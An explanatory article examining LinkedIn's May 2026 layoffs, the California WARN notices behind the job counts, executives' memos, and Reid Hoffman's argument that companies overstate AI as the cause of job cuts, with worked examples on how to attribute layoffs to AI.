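# LinkedIn's May 2026 job cuts and Reid Hoffman's warning against blaming AI

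## What LinkedIn announced and what Hoffman wrote

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, is a professional networking platform that sells recruiting tools and subscriptions. In May 2026 it had more than 17,500 full-time employees worldwide, and on 13 May its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told them that he was cutting jobs. About a week earlier, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had warned in a short post on X that companies would probably announce more layoffs "because" of AI, and that people should look for other causes too. Hoffman wrote this before LinkedIn announced anything, and he named no company, but press reports on 14 May linked his warning to the cuts, so readers could easily mistake it for a comment on LinkedIn.

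Still, the pairing raises a fair question about how much of the job-cutting AI caused, both at LinkedIn and in the rest of the technology industry, which was shedding tens of thousands of jobs that spring. The answer depends partly on which of several quite different things people mean by "because of AI".

### The order of events

Hoffman wrote his post on or before 7 May, by which date the Times of India had published the full text in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has a 'reminder' for everyone on AI layoffs* (2026). He expected "more layoffs announced 'because' of AI", since such an announcement "makes companies seem strong and moving forward". He asked readers not to ignore "other factors, including hiring trends 2020-2023, that might be present".

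That is nearly all of the two-sentence post. Hoffman signalled his scepticism by putting "because" in quotation marks. The only alternative explanation he named was pandemic overhiring, meaning hiring between 2020 and 2023 beyond what a company's later business could support, and he wrote only that it "might" be present. He did not write that nobody loses a job to AI, or that executives were lying.

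Hoffman had other layoffs to react to besides LinkedIn's. In the same week, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that it would cut 700 employees, 14% of its workforce, and cited both the crypto market and a plan to reorganise around "AI-native pods". Snap had cut 1,000 jobs in April. Block, a payments company, was cutting about 40% of its staff, and Meta was preparing to lay off some 8,000 people on 20 May. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology job cuts, had already counted more than 92,000 that year.

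*LinkedIn planning to lay off 5% of staff in latest tech-sector cuts* (Reuters, 2026) reported the layoffs on Wednesday 13 May, citing two people familiar with the plan. Shapero's memo to employees reached the press the same day. He had taken over in late April, when his predecessor Ryan Roslansky moved to an AI role inside Microsoft, according to The Next Web (2026). By 13 May, the Layoffs.fyi count for the year had passed 103,000, compared with just over 124,000 in all of 2025. LinkedIn's notices to the state of California are dated 15 May and list 13 July as the layoffs' effective date. On 1 December, the San Francisco Chronicle reported a further, much smaller set of cuts in the state.

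### How many jobs, and where

LinkedIn gave no total for the cuts. The widely reported figure of 5% came from one of Reuters' two sources, who spoke anonymously and put the cut at "about" that share of the workforce. The other common figure, 875 jobs, is 5% of a workforce of 17,500, a calculation Engadget made in *LinkedIn is reportedly laying off five percent of its workforce*. Both inputs are approximate. If "about 5%" means anything between 4.5% and 5.5%, the cut would be roughly 790 to 960 jobs. The Next Web inferred 900 to 1,000 from the same headcount, which would require a cut of 5.1% to 5.7%.

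Business Chief, in *LinkedIn's CEO Announces Layoffs Despite Growth in Revenue*, attributed the 5% to Shapero's memo, but also reported that a LinkedIn spokesperson disputed the percentage and would not give another. The true figure could be lower or higher. By December, Mullick (2026), in *LinkedIn, Cisco announce 252 more Bay area job cuts*, was reporting a global reduction of "approximately 875 positions" without mentioning the anonymous source or the multiplication behind that estimate.

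The most reliable number is 606 job cuts, for California alone, because LinkedIn had to report it in a WARN notice. A Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) notice is the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires larger employers to file. The federal rules apply to employers with 100 or more full-time workers, and a layoff of 50 to 499 people triggers them only if it affects at least a third of the full-time staff at one site. California's rules are stricter. According to *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, a guide from the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), an establishment with 75 or more workers must give notice of any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, whatever share of the workforce they make up. The employer must write to the affected workers, the EDD, the local workforce board and the head of the local government at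 least 60 days ahead. The notice must state the site, the job titles, the number of people under each title and the date of the first departures. The EDD's list of required contents does not include a reason for the layoff, so a notice can show which jobs an employer is cutting without showing whether AI had anything to do with it.

EDD (2026) broke down the LinkedIn cuts by site in its public list of notices, and Layoff Tracker, a website that collects such filings, put the total at 606. The 70 cuts in the right-hand column emerged in December.

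| Site in California | Notices of 15 May 2026 | Notices reported on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | 352 | 41 |
| San Francisco | 108 | 10 |
| Remote workers | 66 | none reported |
| Sunnyvale | 59 | 19 |
| Carpinteria | 21 | none reported |
| Total | 606 | 70 |

A state filing cannot confirm a global total, because it covers only that state's workers. US law does not cover LinkedIn staff in Ireland or Austria, and a small layoff in another American state may fall below the threshold for notice. California's figure of 606 planned cuts sets a minimum of about 3.5% of LinkedIn's 17,500 employees. *LinkedIn announces round of redundancies* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that up to 80 of 1,800 jobs in Dublin were also at risk. Adding all 80 gives 686, or 3.9%. To reach 875, LinkedIn would have had to cut another 190 or so jobs in the rest of the United States and the world. This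 seems quite possible, so 5% is believable, but the filings fit 4.5% or 6% just as well. They also count planned dismissals, and fewer people may leave if some find other posts inside the company.

The cuts reached most of the main functions. Shapero's memo named the Global Business Organization (LinkedIn's commercial arm), marketing, engineering and product, and LinkedIn was also closing an office in Graz, Austria, as Engadget reported. DanvilleSanRamon (2026), a local news site, used job titles in the California notices to find that about two-thirds of the 606 people, around 400, were staff or managers in software development.

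On its own, that last detail is weak evidence that AI led to the cuts, even though many software developers in Silicon Valley now have AI write code for them. LinkedIn's headquarters is on the border of Mountain View and Sunnyvale, and a technology company's headquarters presumably employs a lot of engineers, so almost any large cut there would affect them. It would be more useful to compare the engineers' share of the cuts with their share of LinkedIn's Californian workforce before May. If they made up two-thirds of the cuts but only half of the staff, they were cut disproportionately, though not necessarily because of AI.

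The end date reported for the December cuts is not yet established. Mullick, drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle's account of the state notices, reported that the 70 jobs would end on 12 July 2027. *灣區科技裁員潮未止 思科LinkedIn再裁252人* (2026), a Chinese-language report in 星島日報 that relied on the New York Post, also put the departures in July 2027 and added that the notices gave no reason for the cuts. July 2027 is more than seven months after the notices became public. In May, LinkedIn stayed close to the legal minimum, with 13 July falling 61 days after Shapero's memo, and Cisco, whose 182 cuts appeared in the same reports as LinkedIn's December cuts, set its own date at 19 January. LinkedIn may have given more warning than the law requires, but the date could also be an error in the paperwork. The two press accounts can't rule out an error, because both go back to the same notices.

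### When is a job cut "because of AI"?

One of Reuters' sources said that the layoffs were not meant to replace jobs at LinkedIn with AI. If that is accurate, it rules out one way in which AI can be the reason for a job cut, but at least two others remain possible.

A *labour-saving cut* is a job cut an employer makes because AI already lets fewer people produce the same output. For example, if thirty people used to answer customers' questions and a chatbot now handles a third of those questions, twenty people can answer the rest. This is what most readers picture when they hear that AI took someone's job.

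An *anticipatory cut* is a job cut that an employer makes because it expects AI to save labour later. The work still needs doing when the employees leave. AI tools take it over later if the forecast is right. Otherwise, the remaining staff work longer hours, the work goes undone, or the company quietly hires again.

A *funding cut* is one that frees money for AI spending, whether or not AI does the work of those who leave. Someone who organises conferences can lose her job to AI in this sense even though no AI can organise a conference. Much of the AI spending is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees on 30 April that the company's cuts followed from its capital spending and not from AI tools replacing workers, according to the Times of India story that carried Hoffman's post.

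*AI washing* means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that have other main causes. Business writers had earlier used the phrase for companies that exaggerate the AI in their products. The Times of India credited the newer sense to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said at a conference in March 2026 that almost every company with layoffs blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI". The definition also covers executives who sincerely but wrongly believe that AI is the main cause of a cut.

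The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, made the accusation most bluntly. He argued that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting, so "it just can't have been AI" (quoted in Fortune by Angelo, 2026). If he is right about the technology, AI had not replaced the workers, but his conclusion still does not follow. Employers could have cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later, or because they wanted the money to invest in AI.

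A more careful way to settle such disputes is the *counterfactual test*: would the employer have made the same cut, at that size and time, without AI? "Without AI" can mean different things, so a single layoff can pass one version of the test and fail another. For a labour-saving cut, you imagine the company without its AI tools. For an anticipatory cut, you keep the tools but remove the managers' expectations about AI. For a funding cut, you remove the spending on AI.

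An invented company shows how. Marlow Software has 10,000 employees, each of whom costs it $200,000 a year. In May 2026 it announces that it will cut 1,000 of them. The management's private list looks like this:

- 400 salespeople, whom Marlow hired in 2021 for a product that never sold;
- 150 support staff, whose customers already get their answers from a chatbot;
- 200 junior engineers, whose work the managers expect AI to do from next year;
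- 250 marketing and events staff, whose pay, $50 million a year, will go towards data centres.

Marlow's chief executive tells the press that the company is cutting 1,000 jobs because of AI. If he means that AI now does these people's work, the statement is true of only 150 of them. If he means that the cut would have been smaller without AI, he is right, because Marlow would have dismissed only the 400 salespeople. If he means that AI is the main cause, the answer depends on how the causes are counted. Overhiring accounts for 400 jobs, more than any single AI cause, but the AI causes together account for 600. Using the same correct figures, a critic who compares the causes one by one will call this AI washing, and the chief executive, who adds up the AI causes, will deny it.

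Timing makes the problem worse. Suppose the board would otherwise have kept the 400 salespeople until the spring of 2027, but dismissed them early to get all the bad news out in one announcement. Without AI, nobody at Marlow would have lost a job in May 2026. Under the strict form of the test, which covers both the size and the timing of the cuts, AI therefore counts as the cause of all 1,000, even though 400 of these people would have lost their jobs a year later anyway.

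Some job cuts also have two causes, either of which would have been enough. Suppose that 100 of the 150 support staff looked after a product that Marlow was about to shut down. They would lose their jobs to the closure even without the chatbot, and to the chatbot, which answers the questions, even if the product stayed. Under the test, neither AI nor the closure counts as the cause of these 100 cuts. On the original timetable, AI's share therefore drops from 600 jobs to 500, exactly half the total, although the chatbot does as much work as before.

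Hoffman's post is compatible with every version of Marlow. He asked people to notice other factors that might be present, and 400 salespeople hired during the 2021 boom are such a factor even where AI accounts for most of the cut. The charge of AI washing is a stronger claim, because it requires showing that the other causes outweigh AI. You would want the private list to show that, but outsiders to a real company usually have only the announcement, the headcounts and the accounts.

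## LinkedIn's own explanation

Shapero did not mention AI in the memo he sent to staff on 13 May. He wrote that LinkedIn had to achieve much more through its products "while continuing to operate more profitably". To do this, he said, it needed agile teams working on its highest priorities and had to shift investment towards "areas such as infrastructure". Besides cutting jobs, he was reducing spending on marketing campaigns, vendors, customer events and underused offices, according to the full text in IBTimes UK's *Read LinkedIn CEO's Internal Memo Announcing Layoffs*. A spokesperson called the changes part of "regular business planning".

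LinkedIn's explanation is most persuasive as an account of a healthy company moving money from less useful work to more useful work. If LinkedIn had only wanted AI to do its employees' jobs, it would have had no reason to cut back on customer events. The timing also supports the spokesperson's account. Microsoft's fiscal year begins on 1 July, so managers are presumably settling the next year's budgets by mid-May. LinkedIn had also laid people off exactly a year before. Ashwin Ravi, an engineering leader who lost his team that day, recalled that "the hammer fell on the morning of May 13th, 2025", IBTimes UK reported. Two years are weak evidence of a pattern, but if LinkedIn does cut staff every May, that would explain the timing of the 2026 cuts without AI.

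AI could still explain the size of the cuts. "Regular business planning" describes how a company reaches a decision, and a company could decide through that process to replace many of its employees with AI.

The only outright denial came from one of Reuters' anonymous sources, and other outlets changed it when they repeated it. Reuters reported that the rationale "was not for artificial intelligence to replace jobs at LinkedIn". Engadget wrote that LinkedIn was not explicitly citing AI as a reason, which describes the company's announcement but leaves its motives open. Business Chief attributed to "representatives of the business" a statement that the decision was unrelated to AI replacing roles, which makes one unnamed person's remark read like an official position. The Reuters version is the most reliable, and it denies only that the cuts were meant to replace jobs with AI.

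### What the product chief added

Hari Srinivasan, who had become chief product officer of what LinkedIn calls its "Ecosystem" in March, wrote to his own staff on the same day. Business Insider obtained his memo, and the blog Business News Orange County reposted the article with the full text. Srinivasan gave two reasons for the changes:

- LinkedIn now had "tools that let us ship faster", and it needed an organisational structure that could make use of them.
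- Infrastructure costs would grow "as we deliver more intelligent products", which would force LinkedIn to choose between priorities.

He didn't use the word AI in either sentence. But a few lines later he wrote that LinkedIn's fastest teams "leverage AI to move quickly", and by "more intelligent products" he presumably meant products with more AI.

The marketing chief, Jessica Jensen, was similarly open, telling staff in her memo to expect "new AI-enabled tools and workflows", according to Business Chief. The news site Index.vn summarised her reasons as tougher competition for growth, rising infrastructure expenses and the way AI was changing work. Both department heads mentioned AI when explaining the cuts to their own staff, while the chief executive, writing to everyone, mentioned only infrastructure.

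All of this is consistent with the denial. According to the infrastructure explanation, LinkedIn is cutting payroll to pay for computers.

The reason about faster tools best fits a cut made in anticipation of later gains. Srinivasan wrote that LinkedIn already had the tools but still had to reorganise to benefit from them, so he seems to have expected much of the gain to come later. An executive could believe this and sincerely deny that AI was replacing anyone, since human engineers would still do the work with AI's help. The denial is a problem only if "replace" covers every case in which a team needs fewer people because it has AI. In that broad sense, Srinivasan's plan for leaner teams sounds a good deal like replacement.

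Still, faster work is not in itself a reason to employ fewer people. If ten engineers used to ship one new feature a month and now ship two, LinkedIn can keep all ten and get twice as many features, or keep five and get as many as before. Srinivasan did not say why LinkedIn preferred, at least in part, to have fewer people, but his other reason may explain it. If computing is about to cost more, the company may feel it cannot afford both the extra features and the full payroll.

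### Which of the measures depend on AI?

Srinivasan and Jensen also described what they were changing. The table sorts these measures by the kind of cut that each most resembles.

| Measure | Reason that management gave | Kind of cut |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller product teams with fewer layers of management | The fastest teams already work this way and use AI | Anticipatory, or labour-saving where the tools already save work |
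| A shared service for content design and user research | Findings must spread faster as teams build faster | Ordinary reorganisation, possibly anticipatory |
| Instructors make courses that LinkedIn used to produce itself | In-house production costs too much and cannot keep up with learners | Ordinary cost-cutting, or a funding cut if the savings go to AI infrastructure |
| Merged marketing groups and less paid advertising | Competition, infrastructure costs and new AI tools | Funding cut, partly anticipatory |

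The argument that AI explains the cuts is strongest for the product teams. Managers spend much of their time coordinating people, so if AI lets four engineers do what eight did, there is less to coordinate and a layer of management may become unnecessary. But companies removed layers long before they had AI, and Srinivasan's evidence doesn't show that AI made teams faster. He observed that the fastest teams were focused, had few layers and used AI. Any one of these could explain their speed, or they may have better engineers or easier products. To find out, LinkedIn would have to give the same AI tools to some teams with many layers and some with few, and compare how much they ship.

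The change to research makes sense even without AI. LinkedIn had placed its content designers and user researchers inside individual product teams. In a shared service, they form a central pool that any team can call on, so researchers can move to whichever team needs them and LinkedIn needs fewer of them. Srinivasan said that faster teams need insights to travel faster. That seems to be a reason to keep more researchers, because a team that builds twice as many things has twice as many to test with users. His explanation supports a cut only if product teams do the routine research themselves, and he did tell them to use "off the shelf UX resources" (UX means user experience, or how a product feels to use). Those could be AI tools, but they could equally be templates and ready-made surveys.

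AI matters least to the change in courses, where LinkedIn is replacing employees with other people. LinkedIn's own staff had been producing teaching material on a large scale. Under the new model, outside instructors make courses and license them to LinkedIn, and the in-house team keeps only the work that Srinivasan considered "best built internally". Srinivasan treated the closure of the Graz office as part of the same change, and also linked it to a wish to reduce office space.

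Unlike the private list at the fictional Marlow Software, these memos don't include the number of jobs cut under each measure. Neither Shapero nor Srinivasan gave a figure for the infrastructure costs, and Srinivasan didn't report how much faster the product teams had become. If the changes in courses and research account for most of the cuts, the spokesperson's dull phrase describes them fairly. If most of those who left were engineers and their managers, as the job titles in the California notices suggest for that state, AI tools are more likely to have contributed.

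### Why a growing company cuts staff

LinkedIn's revenue was growing before the job cuts. Microsoft (2026) reported that it was 12% higher in January to March than a year earlier, or 9% higher with the effect of exchange rates removed. On the earnings call of 29 April, two weeks before the cuts, Microsoft forecast growth of about 10% for the following quarter. It expected exchange rates to add only about one percentage point to growth in the division that includes LinkedIn. If they add the same to LinkedIn's own growth, its underlying growth will stay at about 9%.

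AI was contributing to that growth. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that LinkedIn's hiring agents were bringing in more than $450 million a year at their current pace. These agents are AI systems that look for candidates, screen them and draft messages to them for recruiters.

Profit is harder to judge. The January–March results give growth rates for LinkedIn but not its profit or its revenue in dollars. Microsoft reports LinkedIn together with its Office and business software, in a division whose operating profit was 60% of revenue that quarter. LinkedIn's own margin could be much lower, and it could have been rising or falling when Shapero wrote that the company had to become more profitable.

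A company's profit can fall even as its revenue grows. An imaginary company with revenue of $100 million might spend $50 million on staff and $20 million on computers, leaving a profit of $30 million, or a 30% margin. The next year, revenue grows by 10% to $110 million, but computers cost $32 million because the company has added AI features. If payroll stays the same, profit falls to $28 million and the margin to about 25%. Restoring the 30% margin requires a profit of $33 million, which leaves $45 million for staff, so the company has to cut payroll by a tenth.

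Growth is also uneven within a company. Reuters' source said LinkedIn was moving people to the areas where its business was growing. A company with too many video producers and too few machine-learning engineers can't easily retrain one as the other, so it may lay off producers and hire engineers even in a good year.

LinkedIn's 12% growth is good evidence against the explanation that it cut jobs because customers were leaving. It doesn't show whether AI was the cause, because a company might report similar growth whether it wanted to fund AI or close a weak business.

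### Did LinkedIn's staff pay for Microsoft's data centres?

Several press reports mention the layoffs alongside Microsoft's spending. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s LinkedIn Is Cutting Jobs in Latest Industry Cull* (2026), for example, describes a background of years of job cuts at Microsoft amid a "margin-straining build-out of data centers". On the April call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, forecast capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion for calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices.

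Cutting LinkedIn's payroll could make no visible difference to spending of that size. If LinkedIn cut 875 jobs and each cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, the saving would be about $260 million a year, or what Microsoft planned to spend on data centres and equipment every twelve hours. Microsoft also did not need the money. Its operations brought in $46.7 billion of cash in the first three months of 2026, more than the $30.9 billion it paid for property and equipment.

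Most of this spending isn't for LinkedIn. Microsoft is building mainly for the customers of Azure, its cloud business, and LinkedIn's computing is "a rounding error" by comparison, according to TechRadar's *LinkedIn says it won't be spending big on AI hardware this year*. LinkedIn doesn't run on Azure. It planned to move there but gave up in 2022 and committed to its own data centres in Oregon, Texas and Virginia.

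A looser connection is more believable. Microsoft may be asking all its businesses to limit payroll because AI spending is reducing profit margins across the group. Hood reported that Microsoft had fewer employees than a year earlier and expected the number to keep falling in the next fiscal year. According to the Business Insider article, she had also written to employees about "tighter, more accountable squads", which sounds much like Srinivasan's "agile teams" with "fewer layers". But executives often copy one another's vocabulary, so a headcount or savings target that Microsoft had set for LinkedIn would be better evidence.

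Some weeks before LinkedIn's cuts, Microsoft also offered long-serving US employees money to retire voluntarily. Engadget reported that up to 7% of Microsoft's workforce was eligible, while the Miami Herald, citing CNBC, applied the 7% to US employees alone. Hood set aside roughly $900 million for the programme in her April forecast, but it cost less than that, as Quartz (2026) reported in July. Microsoft was prepared to pay a large sum up front to reduce its payroll later. This shows how much it wanted fewer employees, but not whether AI was the reason or whether LinkedIn's cuts were part of the same plan.

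### Did the infrastructure costs grow?

Srinivasan's second reason was a forecast, which can be partly checked against later reports. In August, LinkedIn's two chief technology officers told WIRED that the company would not expand its AI data centres that fiscal year. LinkedIn would hold its investment in GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, steady until June 2027 and keep its total computing and storage capacity about the same.

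They said they could do this because LinkedIn had doubled its GPU efficiency over the previous six months. Engineers trained small models, which are cheaper to run, to imitate larger ones. They also scheduled work so that machines spent less time idle, and moved some tasks from GPUs to ordinary processors, which cost less and use less electricity.

This fits poorly with the memo. In May, managers were presumably budgeting for the same fiscal year in which LinkedIn chose not to expand. If the efficiency gains took six months, LinkedIn had been working on them since about February, so its executives probably had some idea in May that they could slow the growth in costs. LinkedIn doesn't seem to have moved salaries straight into a much larger stock of AI chips, at least for the first year.

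But a company can keep the same number of machines and still pay more for them. Raghu Hiremagalur, the technology chief for infrastructure, told WIRED that some servers had tripled in price within a few months. LinkedIn had bought some hardware early, but it still had to replace old machines as they wore out. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they use it, so machines that LinkedIn bought in 2025 would still reduce its profits in 2027.

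Hiremagalur also confirmed the problem behind Srinivasan's forecast. He said the cost of each query to the site had been rising and the amount of stored data was doubling every year, which was "not a sustainable place to be". Managers facing these rising costs might well cut jobs and limit new hardware at the same time. In that case, the August plan is a second response to the same worry and does not show that the worry was an excuse.

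The plan may not last, since LinkedIn now reviews its computing needs quarter by quarter. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, warned in the same article that companies that freeze spending may eventually have to end the freeze or scale back their AI ambitions. LinkedIn has also flattened some of its AI costs by swapping out some of OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *LinkedIn Swapped Out Some OpenAI Models to Keep Its Server Costs Flat*.

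Some of the money from the job cuts may have paid for more expensive replacement servers, and some may have become profit, which Shapero had also asked for. The cuts count as a funding cut only to the extent that the money paid for AI, and LinkedIn hasn't published how it was divided. The savings on computing don't settle the counterfactual test, which depends on the bill Shapero expected when he decided on the cuts in May, even if his engineers later found ways to avoid much of it.

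## Hoffman's case that AI gets too much of the blame

Shapero never publicly blamed AI for LinkedIn's cuts, so Hoffman's warning applies less to LinkedIn than to a company like Block, whose chief executive did blame AI. But the post shortened an argument Hoffman had been making since at least February, and the longer version also has implications for companies that keep quiet about AI.

Hoffman made the argument most fully on 11 February, in *Making sense of the layoff wave* (2026), an episode of Possible, the podcast he hosts with Aria Finger. Finger began with the news that US companies had announced 108,000 job cuts in January, the most for any January since the Great Recession. Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half of them. She asked whether AI was really the cause.

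Put as premises and a conclusion, Hoffman's answer runs roughly like this:

- Companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2023, and many of today's layoffs correct for that.
- A company that blames AI for a layoff looks strong, so executives are tempted to blame AI whatever the real reason.
- A company's statement that AI caused a layoff is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Hoffman supported the second premise with a story about "layoff season". Investors usually take a layoff as a sign that a business is in trouble, so executives don't want to be the only ones announcing one. Once several companies have announced layoffs, others join in even though their finances don't force them to, because nobody will single them out. Executives can also avoid embarrassment by saying that they are cutting jobs because they have adopted the newest technology, which Hoffman called "a signal of strength,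 not weakness". He added that journalists like stories that pit humans against machines, and that the US government would rather people blamed AI than its tariffs. Those two incentives help explain why the AI story spreads, but they aren't evidence of whether it is true of a particular company.

### How weak is the evidence?

An example with invented numbers shows how the two premises work together. In it, 100 companies have each announced a layoff. Of those that cut jobs mainly because of AI, nine in ten say so. Companies that cut jobs mainly for other reasons may blame AI too, and how many do depends on how tempting it is.

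| Situation | AI is the main cause at | Companies that rightly blame AI | Companies that wrongly blame AI | Share of AI explanations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little temptation, AI rarely the cause | 20 companies | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Strong temptation, AI rarely the cause | 20 companies | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Strong temptation, AI often the cause | 60 companies | 54 | 24 | 69% |

Hoffman seems to think the middle row is close to reality. In that row, hearing a company blame AI should raise your estimate that AI was the main cause only from 20% to 27%. But the temptation is just as strong in the bottom row, where most of the AI explanations are true, so temptation alone doesn't show that false blame is widespread. Hoffman's argument also requires other causes, such as pandemic overhiring, to be common, and he gave no figures for how common they are.

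In the middle row, 34 companies don't mention AI, and it is the main cause of the cuts at only two of them. If blaming AI is so attractive, a company that doesn't do it, such as LinkedIn, probably has some other reason for its cuts. This inference depends on the nine-in-ten figure I invented. LinkedIn may also be a special case, because many of its members are looking for work and might dislike hearing that it had automated its own employees' jobs.

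Suppose a company has had 500 more employees than it needs since 2022, but its executives have put off dismissing them for fear of looking weak. In 2026 they finally do it and credit AI, although no software takes over the work and none of the savings go to data centres. If nobody had been talking about AI, the executives would have lacked a good excuse and waited for the next layoff season. Under the strict form of the counterfactual test, AI therefore made the difference. I would still call this AI washing, because the company had 500 people to spare as a result of overhiring.

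### What Hoffman said as the year went on

Hoffman has long expected AI to cost people their jobs. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman says A.I. will destroy jobs* (Gordon, 2023) reported his view that AI would destroy jobs and then help to retrain the workers. In February 2026 he claimed that these job losses had hardly begun. He had asked many people with a view across whole industries whether their data showed AI replacing workers, and they had told him there was "no evidence as yet".

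That testimony comes from people Hoffman didn't name, and he excluded anyone who was just looking for a line that would get media attention. Some people do exaggerate to get attention, but if he decided who was exaggerating partly by whether they reported job losses, the remaining answers would automatically support his view.

He also said he had seen some start-ups and small businesses where one person now did work that had once taken three, but the owners had usually moved the other two to jobs the business had never had the staff for. His own podcast used AI to put out short episodes in many languages, which he said he wouldn't have done otherwise because hiring all the people needed would have cost too much.

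I find this convincing about small, growing companies but less so about large ones, as Hoffman more or less accepted when he turned to customer service. A company with a tiny support team has little reason to automate it. One with a huge support bill might try to replace 70% of the cost with AI and keep its best people for the questions AI can't handle. Hoffman knew of dozens of companies that had already run trials. He expected real displacement to appear first in customer service, perhaps in 2026, and thought it might have started in 2025 in the Philippines and India, where many American companies have their call centres. If so, American layoff figures would miss it, and his contacts could be right that they saw no evidence in US data even if AI was already replacing people who worked for US companies.

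In April he broadened the complaint. "Just about everything is going to be blamed on AI," he said in an interview that Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) reported on the 13th. His examples were rising electricity prices, which he said had "no correlation with the data centers", and recent graduates' trouble finding work, which he blamed on tariffs, military conflicts and the uncertainty they create.

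Uncertainty explains weak hiring better than it explains layoffs. A manager who can't predict next year's tariffs may well postpone recruiting, which hurts graduates most because they don't have jobs yet. Tariffs are a less obvious reason for LinkedIn to dismiss people it already employed while its revenue was growing. They could still hurt LinkedIn indirectly, since companies that stop hiring need fewer recruiting tools, but you'd expect its revenue growth to slow first.

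Hoffman's May post was more modest than his comments on the February podcast. He left out tariffs and his survey of industry contacts, and someone who thinks AI caused most of the year's layoffs could agree with the whole post. The Times of India made it sound stronger by describing Hoffman as arguing that companies were using the AI label to disguise ordinary reasons for job cuts, although he hadn't mentioned disguise.

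Hoffman went much further on stage at Consensus, a 2026 cryptocurrency conference in Miami. According to CEOInterviews' *Reid Hoffman on AI impact on workforce*, he said every company that had so far blamed AI for layoffs, "maybe other than Meta", was making up for having "over-hired because of the pandemic". On this view, none of these layoffs came from higher productivity.

Meta is a strange exception for Hoffman to choose, because Zuckerberg said the company cut payroll to pay for AI. Hoffman considers only two explanations for layoffs, productivity gains and the correction of overhiring, and Meta's reason is neither. The omission matters for LinkedIn, whose managers gave rising infrastructure costs as one reason for its cuts.

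Other companies may have cut staff for both of Hoffman's reasons. In *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*, Angelo (2026) reported that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies were late to make AI-driven staff cuts but conceded that some of Block's own cuts were due to overhiring.

On 21 May, eight days after Shapero's memo, Hoffman published an essay, *Moral Promise Between Companies and Employees*. In its subtitle he warned that people who frame AI "purely as a cost-cutting exercise" will miss the moments that decide who thrives. He had made a similar point at Consensus, saying that a company won't gain a lasting advantage by having three engineers do the work of ten, and should use AI to improve its products and find customers. This may be good advice, but it is about what executives ought to do, and Hoffman would have had little reason to give it if none of them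 were tempted to use AI to save on staff.

### Did he change his mind?

By June, Hoffman allowed that AI might have played a small part in the shortage of entry-level jobs. In an interview recorded on June 17 for Pioneers of AI's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he said the shortage was "not really because of AI", then added, "There may be some of that". He again blamed global turbulence and overhiring. This time he also said that companies had hired on the assumption that remote work would succeed, then found it hard to manage.

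Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, compared these remarks with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating a net of about 11,000 US jobs a month, down from 16,000 in April. The estimate is hard to reconcile with "no evidence" but consistent with "some of that".

Hoffman was answering different questions in February and June, so his remarks don't necessarily show a steady retreat as AI improved and the evidence came in. In February Finger had asked about layoffs, while in June Hoffman was talking about graduates who couldn't find a first job. He had also said in February that AI might start to displace people during 2026, so a small concession four months later was in line with his forecast. In September, Hoffman (2026) complained in *AI for All Americans* that people who want AI developed as fast as possible have little to offer "a worker displaced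 in 2027", which also fits what he had expected.

He did reverse himself on electricity. In the same September essay he wrote that electricity costs were "up 20% because of data centers in places like New Jersey", and criticised enthusiasts for denying the connection, as he himself had in April. Perhaps he had meant then only that there was no nationwide link, but he hadn't said so. Being wrong about power bills doesn't make him wrong about layoffs, which have different causes. But he had used electricity to show how readily people blame AI for things it hasn't done, and by his own later account those people were at least partly right.

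In a Washington Post interview around the same time, Hoffman proposed free AI assistants to help Americans with medical, educational and legal problems, according to *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He wanted the public to have these benefits from the start, not after a difficult transition that might last a generation. The case for this plan doesn't depend on whether AI caused few or most of the 2026 layoffs.

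### Andreessen, Altman and Kapoor

Marc Andreessen agrees with Hoffman about overhiring but thinks it is far more extensive. He told the 20VC podcast that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%, and that AI now gives them a "silver bullet excuse", as Angelo reported.

If "overstaffed by 25%" means having five employees where four would do, 3,500 of LinkedIn's 17,500 employees were surplus. At 75%, the surplus would be 7,500. Cutting about 875 jobs would remove only a small part of either surplus, which is compatible with Andreessen's theory, but layoffs four times as large, or none at all, would be just as compatible. To test the theory, he would have to say how to identify surplus employees before the company dismisses them.

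Andreessen also called the idea of AI displacing labour "100% incorrect". He attributes it to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to share out. He argued that programmers hand much of their work to AI and end up with more to do. The fallacy is real, but it concerns the total number of jobs in an economy. That total can grow while one company replaces its support staff with a chatbot, and those people have still lost their jobs to AI. Hoffman expects this to happen in customer service, and his view is more plausible.

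Andreessen's argument that AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting is also limited in time, since by his own account it was true only until December 2025. It can help explain layoffs that executives planned before then, but LinkedIn announced its cuts five months later.

Sam Altman's complaint that almost every company with layoffs blames AI is about what executives say, and it doesn't show how many jobs AI has replaced. It's also too sweeping, since Shapero announced a layoff without mentioning AI.

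Altman may have popularised the term "AI washing" in its newer sense without inventing it. Angelo credited it loosely to "some tech leaders", including Altman, while the Times of India credited Altman alone, and neither traced its earliest use. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how much a company does for the environment. Hoffman didn't use it in his May post, but he repeated it in the June interview after his host, Rana el Kaliouby, brought it up.

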